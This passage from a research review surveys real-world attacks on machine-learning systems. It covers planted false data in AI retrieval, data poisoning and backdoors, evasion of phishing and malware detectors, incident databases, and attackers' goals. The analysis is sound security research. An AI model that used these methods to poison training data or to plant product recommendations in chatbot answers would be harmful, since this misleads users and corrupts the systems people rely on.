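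*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) gives some idea of how easy retrieval is to exploit. Researchers planted false datasets and asked three AI systems to investigate the topics the data covered. The systems found the false data in 84% of runs and repeated its conclusion without any caveat in about 50%. The false conclusion appeared in 61% of runs with a minimal prompt and 27% with a more critical one. Under the same prompt, detection did not differ measurably between the two attacker goals tested.

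### What incident records leave out

The AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections of its kind, held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The incidents cover every kind of harm from AI, and most involve no attack on a model. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database for their 2023 paper, they found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

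*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that such databases rely on media coverage and voluntary submissions, with no legal duty to disclose. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) adds that few of them cover security, and expects first-hand reports to become more common once laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting mandatory.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with new ones but covers only 32 security incidents. Published accounts usually left out important facts about the company and its system, which made the attackers' motives hard to study. Many incidents resulted from neglect of ordinary security practice.

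The attacker's goal also affects how visible the attack is. The public noticed Tay within a day because it misbehaved towards everyone. A phishing page that gets past a detector raises no alarm, and a backdoor shows no sign until someone uses the trigger. Records therefore probably undercount attacks that cause one chosen error and leave everything else working.

### What practitioners say they fear and what they have seen

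Surveys can uncover incidents that never made the news. In the earliest, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) of Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations and asked each to pick from a list of attacks the one that would affect it most.

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Recovering private data from the model | 4 |
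| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Finding out whose data is in the training set | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |
| Physical adversarial examples | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. Poisoning and backdoors together received seven times as many votes as evasion, but the question was about harm, and an attack can be very harmful without being likely. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject. Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay's fame made poisoning more prominent, and that physical attacks got no votes because none of the organisations made cars or drones.

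In a 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions make that figure much weaker evidence of attacks on AI. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

That leaves five cases, three of evasion and two of poisoning. In one evasion case, job applicants sent in many applications to find out what worked. The other two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In one poisoning case, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, so they delayed or sabotaged the labelling. In the other, the respondent said only that someone had retrained systems to give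 false outputs.

The respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant to their work most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the training data, and those who dismissed evasion most often said the same about the inputs. The sabotaged labels are a reason to doubt the argument about training data, since the attackers worked for a partner company and already had access.

There is little newer evidence. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in cybersecurity worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. With so few people, one or two different answers could have changed that result.

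Company documents show that concern about attacks has spread, but not how often attacks occur. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, quotes a Mastercard report that warns of data poisoning. It also quotes a requirement that suppliers keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against poisoning and backdoors.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

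Most laboratory attacks on neural networks use gradients to find which changes will help the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely do this, because they choose the easiest method that works.

Their main evidence comes from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 evasive pages and found tricks that phishers had used for decades.

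This evidence is weaker because the experts saw only pages that the detector was uncertain about. An attacker who used gradients well would keep changing a page until the detector was confident that it was harmless, as Carlini and Wagner's attack can, and the experts would never see that page. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that whether real attackers compute gradients is an open question, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

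Later papers mostly agree that attackers rarely use gradients in practice. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. According to the 2026 paper on intrusion detectors, there is still no concrete evidence of a gradient-based attack on these systems, and simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more realistic.

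Whether an attack uses gradients may be the wrong test of how realistic it is, however. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients can follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that ordinary hacking can achieve the same aims. Even if no criminal would use a gradient-based attack, it can still help a defender measure how little change is enough for an attack to succeed.

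Academic work on poisoning has also been unrealistic, but in how much of the training data it assumes an attacker can alter. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered in 2023, 13 described attacks that altered 10–30% of the training data, and the rest described attacks that altered more. Few outsiders could do that to a real system. The web-scale attacks partly answer this criticism, because they need only a tiny share of the data and the price of that share is known.

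### Which goals real attackers pursue

The table sorts the cases by attack and goal. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes one of them, a movement that aims to make such models useless.

| Case | Attack | What the attacker wanted | Nearest goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail reports | Poisoning | Spam accepted as legitimate mail | Source/target misclassification |
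| VirusTotal uploads | Poisoning | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tay | Poisoning | Offensive replies | None |
| Sabotaged labels | Poisoning | A worse model | Misclassification in general |
| "Poison AI" movement | Poisoning | Useless models | Misclassification in general |
| Cylance bypass | Evasion, by researchers | Malware accepted as harmless | Source/target misclassification |
| Phishing pages | Evasion | Phishing accepted as harmless | Source/target misclassification |
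| Invented wristband | Retrieved text | A recommendation for one product | Source/target misclassification |

Attackers who stand to make money mostly want a specific answer about their own email, file or product. The published charts rank this goal as the hardest, so they don't predict what these attackers choose. With spam filters and malware scanners, this is partly because there are only two possible answers, so any error about the attacker's email or file gives the answer the attacker wants. That doesn't explain the chatbot cases, because a chatbot could recommend hundreds of wristbands, and a seller gains nothing if it names another company's.

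None of the attackers in these cases aimed for confidence reduction, supposedly the easiest goal. It would have worked against the phishers, whose pages went to human experts because the detector was uncertain about them. None of the attackers in the table wanted targeted misclassification from a meaningless input either, because a spammer has little use for a noise image that is classified as a stop sign.

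The people who wanted to cause general errors had a grievance and no obvious profit motive. The labellers could do damage because they controlled the labels directly. The activists are outsiders, and the success AdNews reports is one false statement in a search summary, not a general loss of accuracy. This is consistent with the theorems and experiments in which general damage required the most poisoned data.

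A low price doesn't predict attackers' choices either. Carlini and colleagues searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for expired domains that someone had bought to serve altered images, and found only a domain speculator showing advertisements. Part of the reason may be that planted web pages give much faster results. A GEO provider can publish an article and then query the chatbot to see whether it worked. The buyer of an expired domain has to wait for a developer to download the images, train a model and release it, and may never find out which model learned from them.
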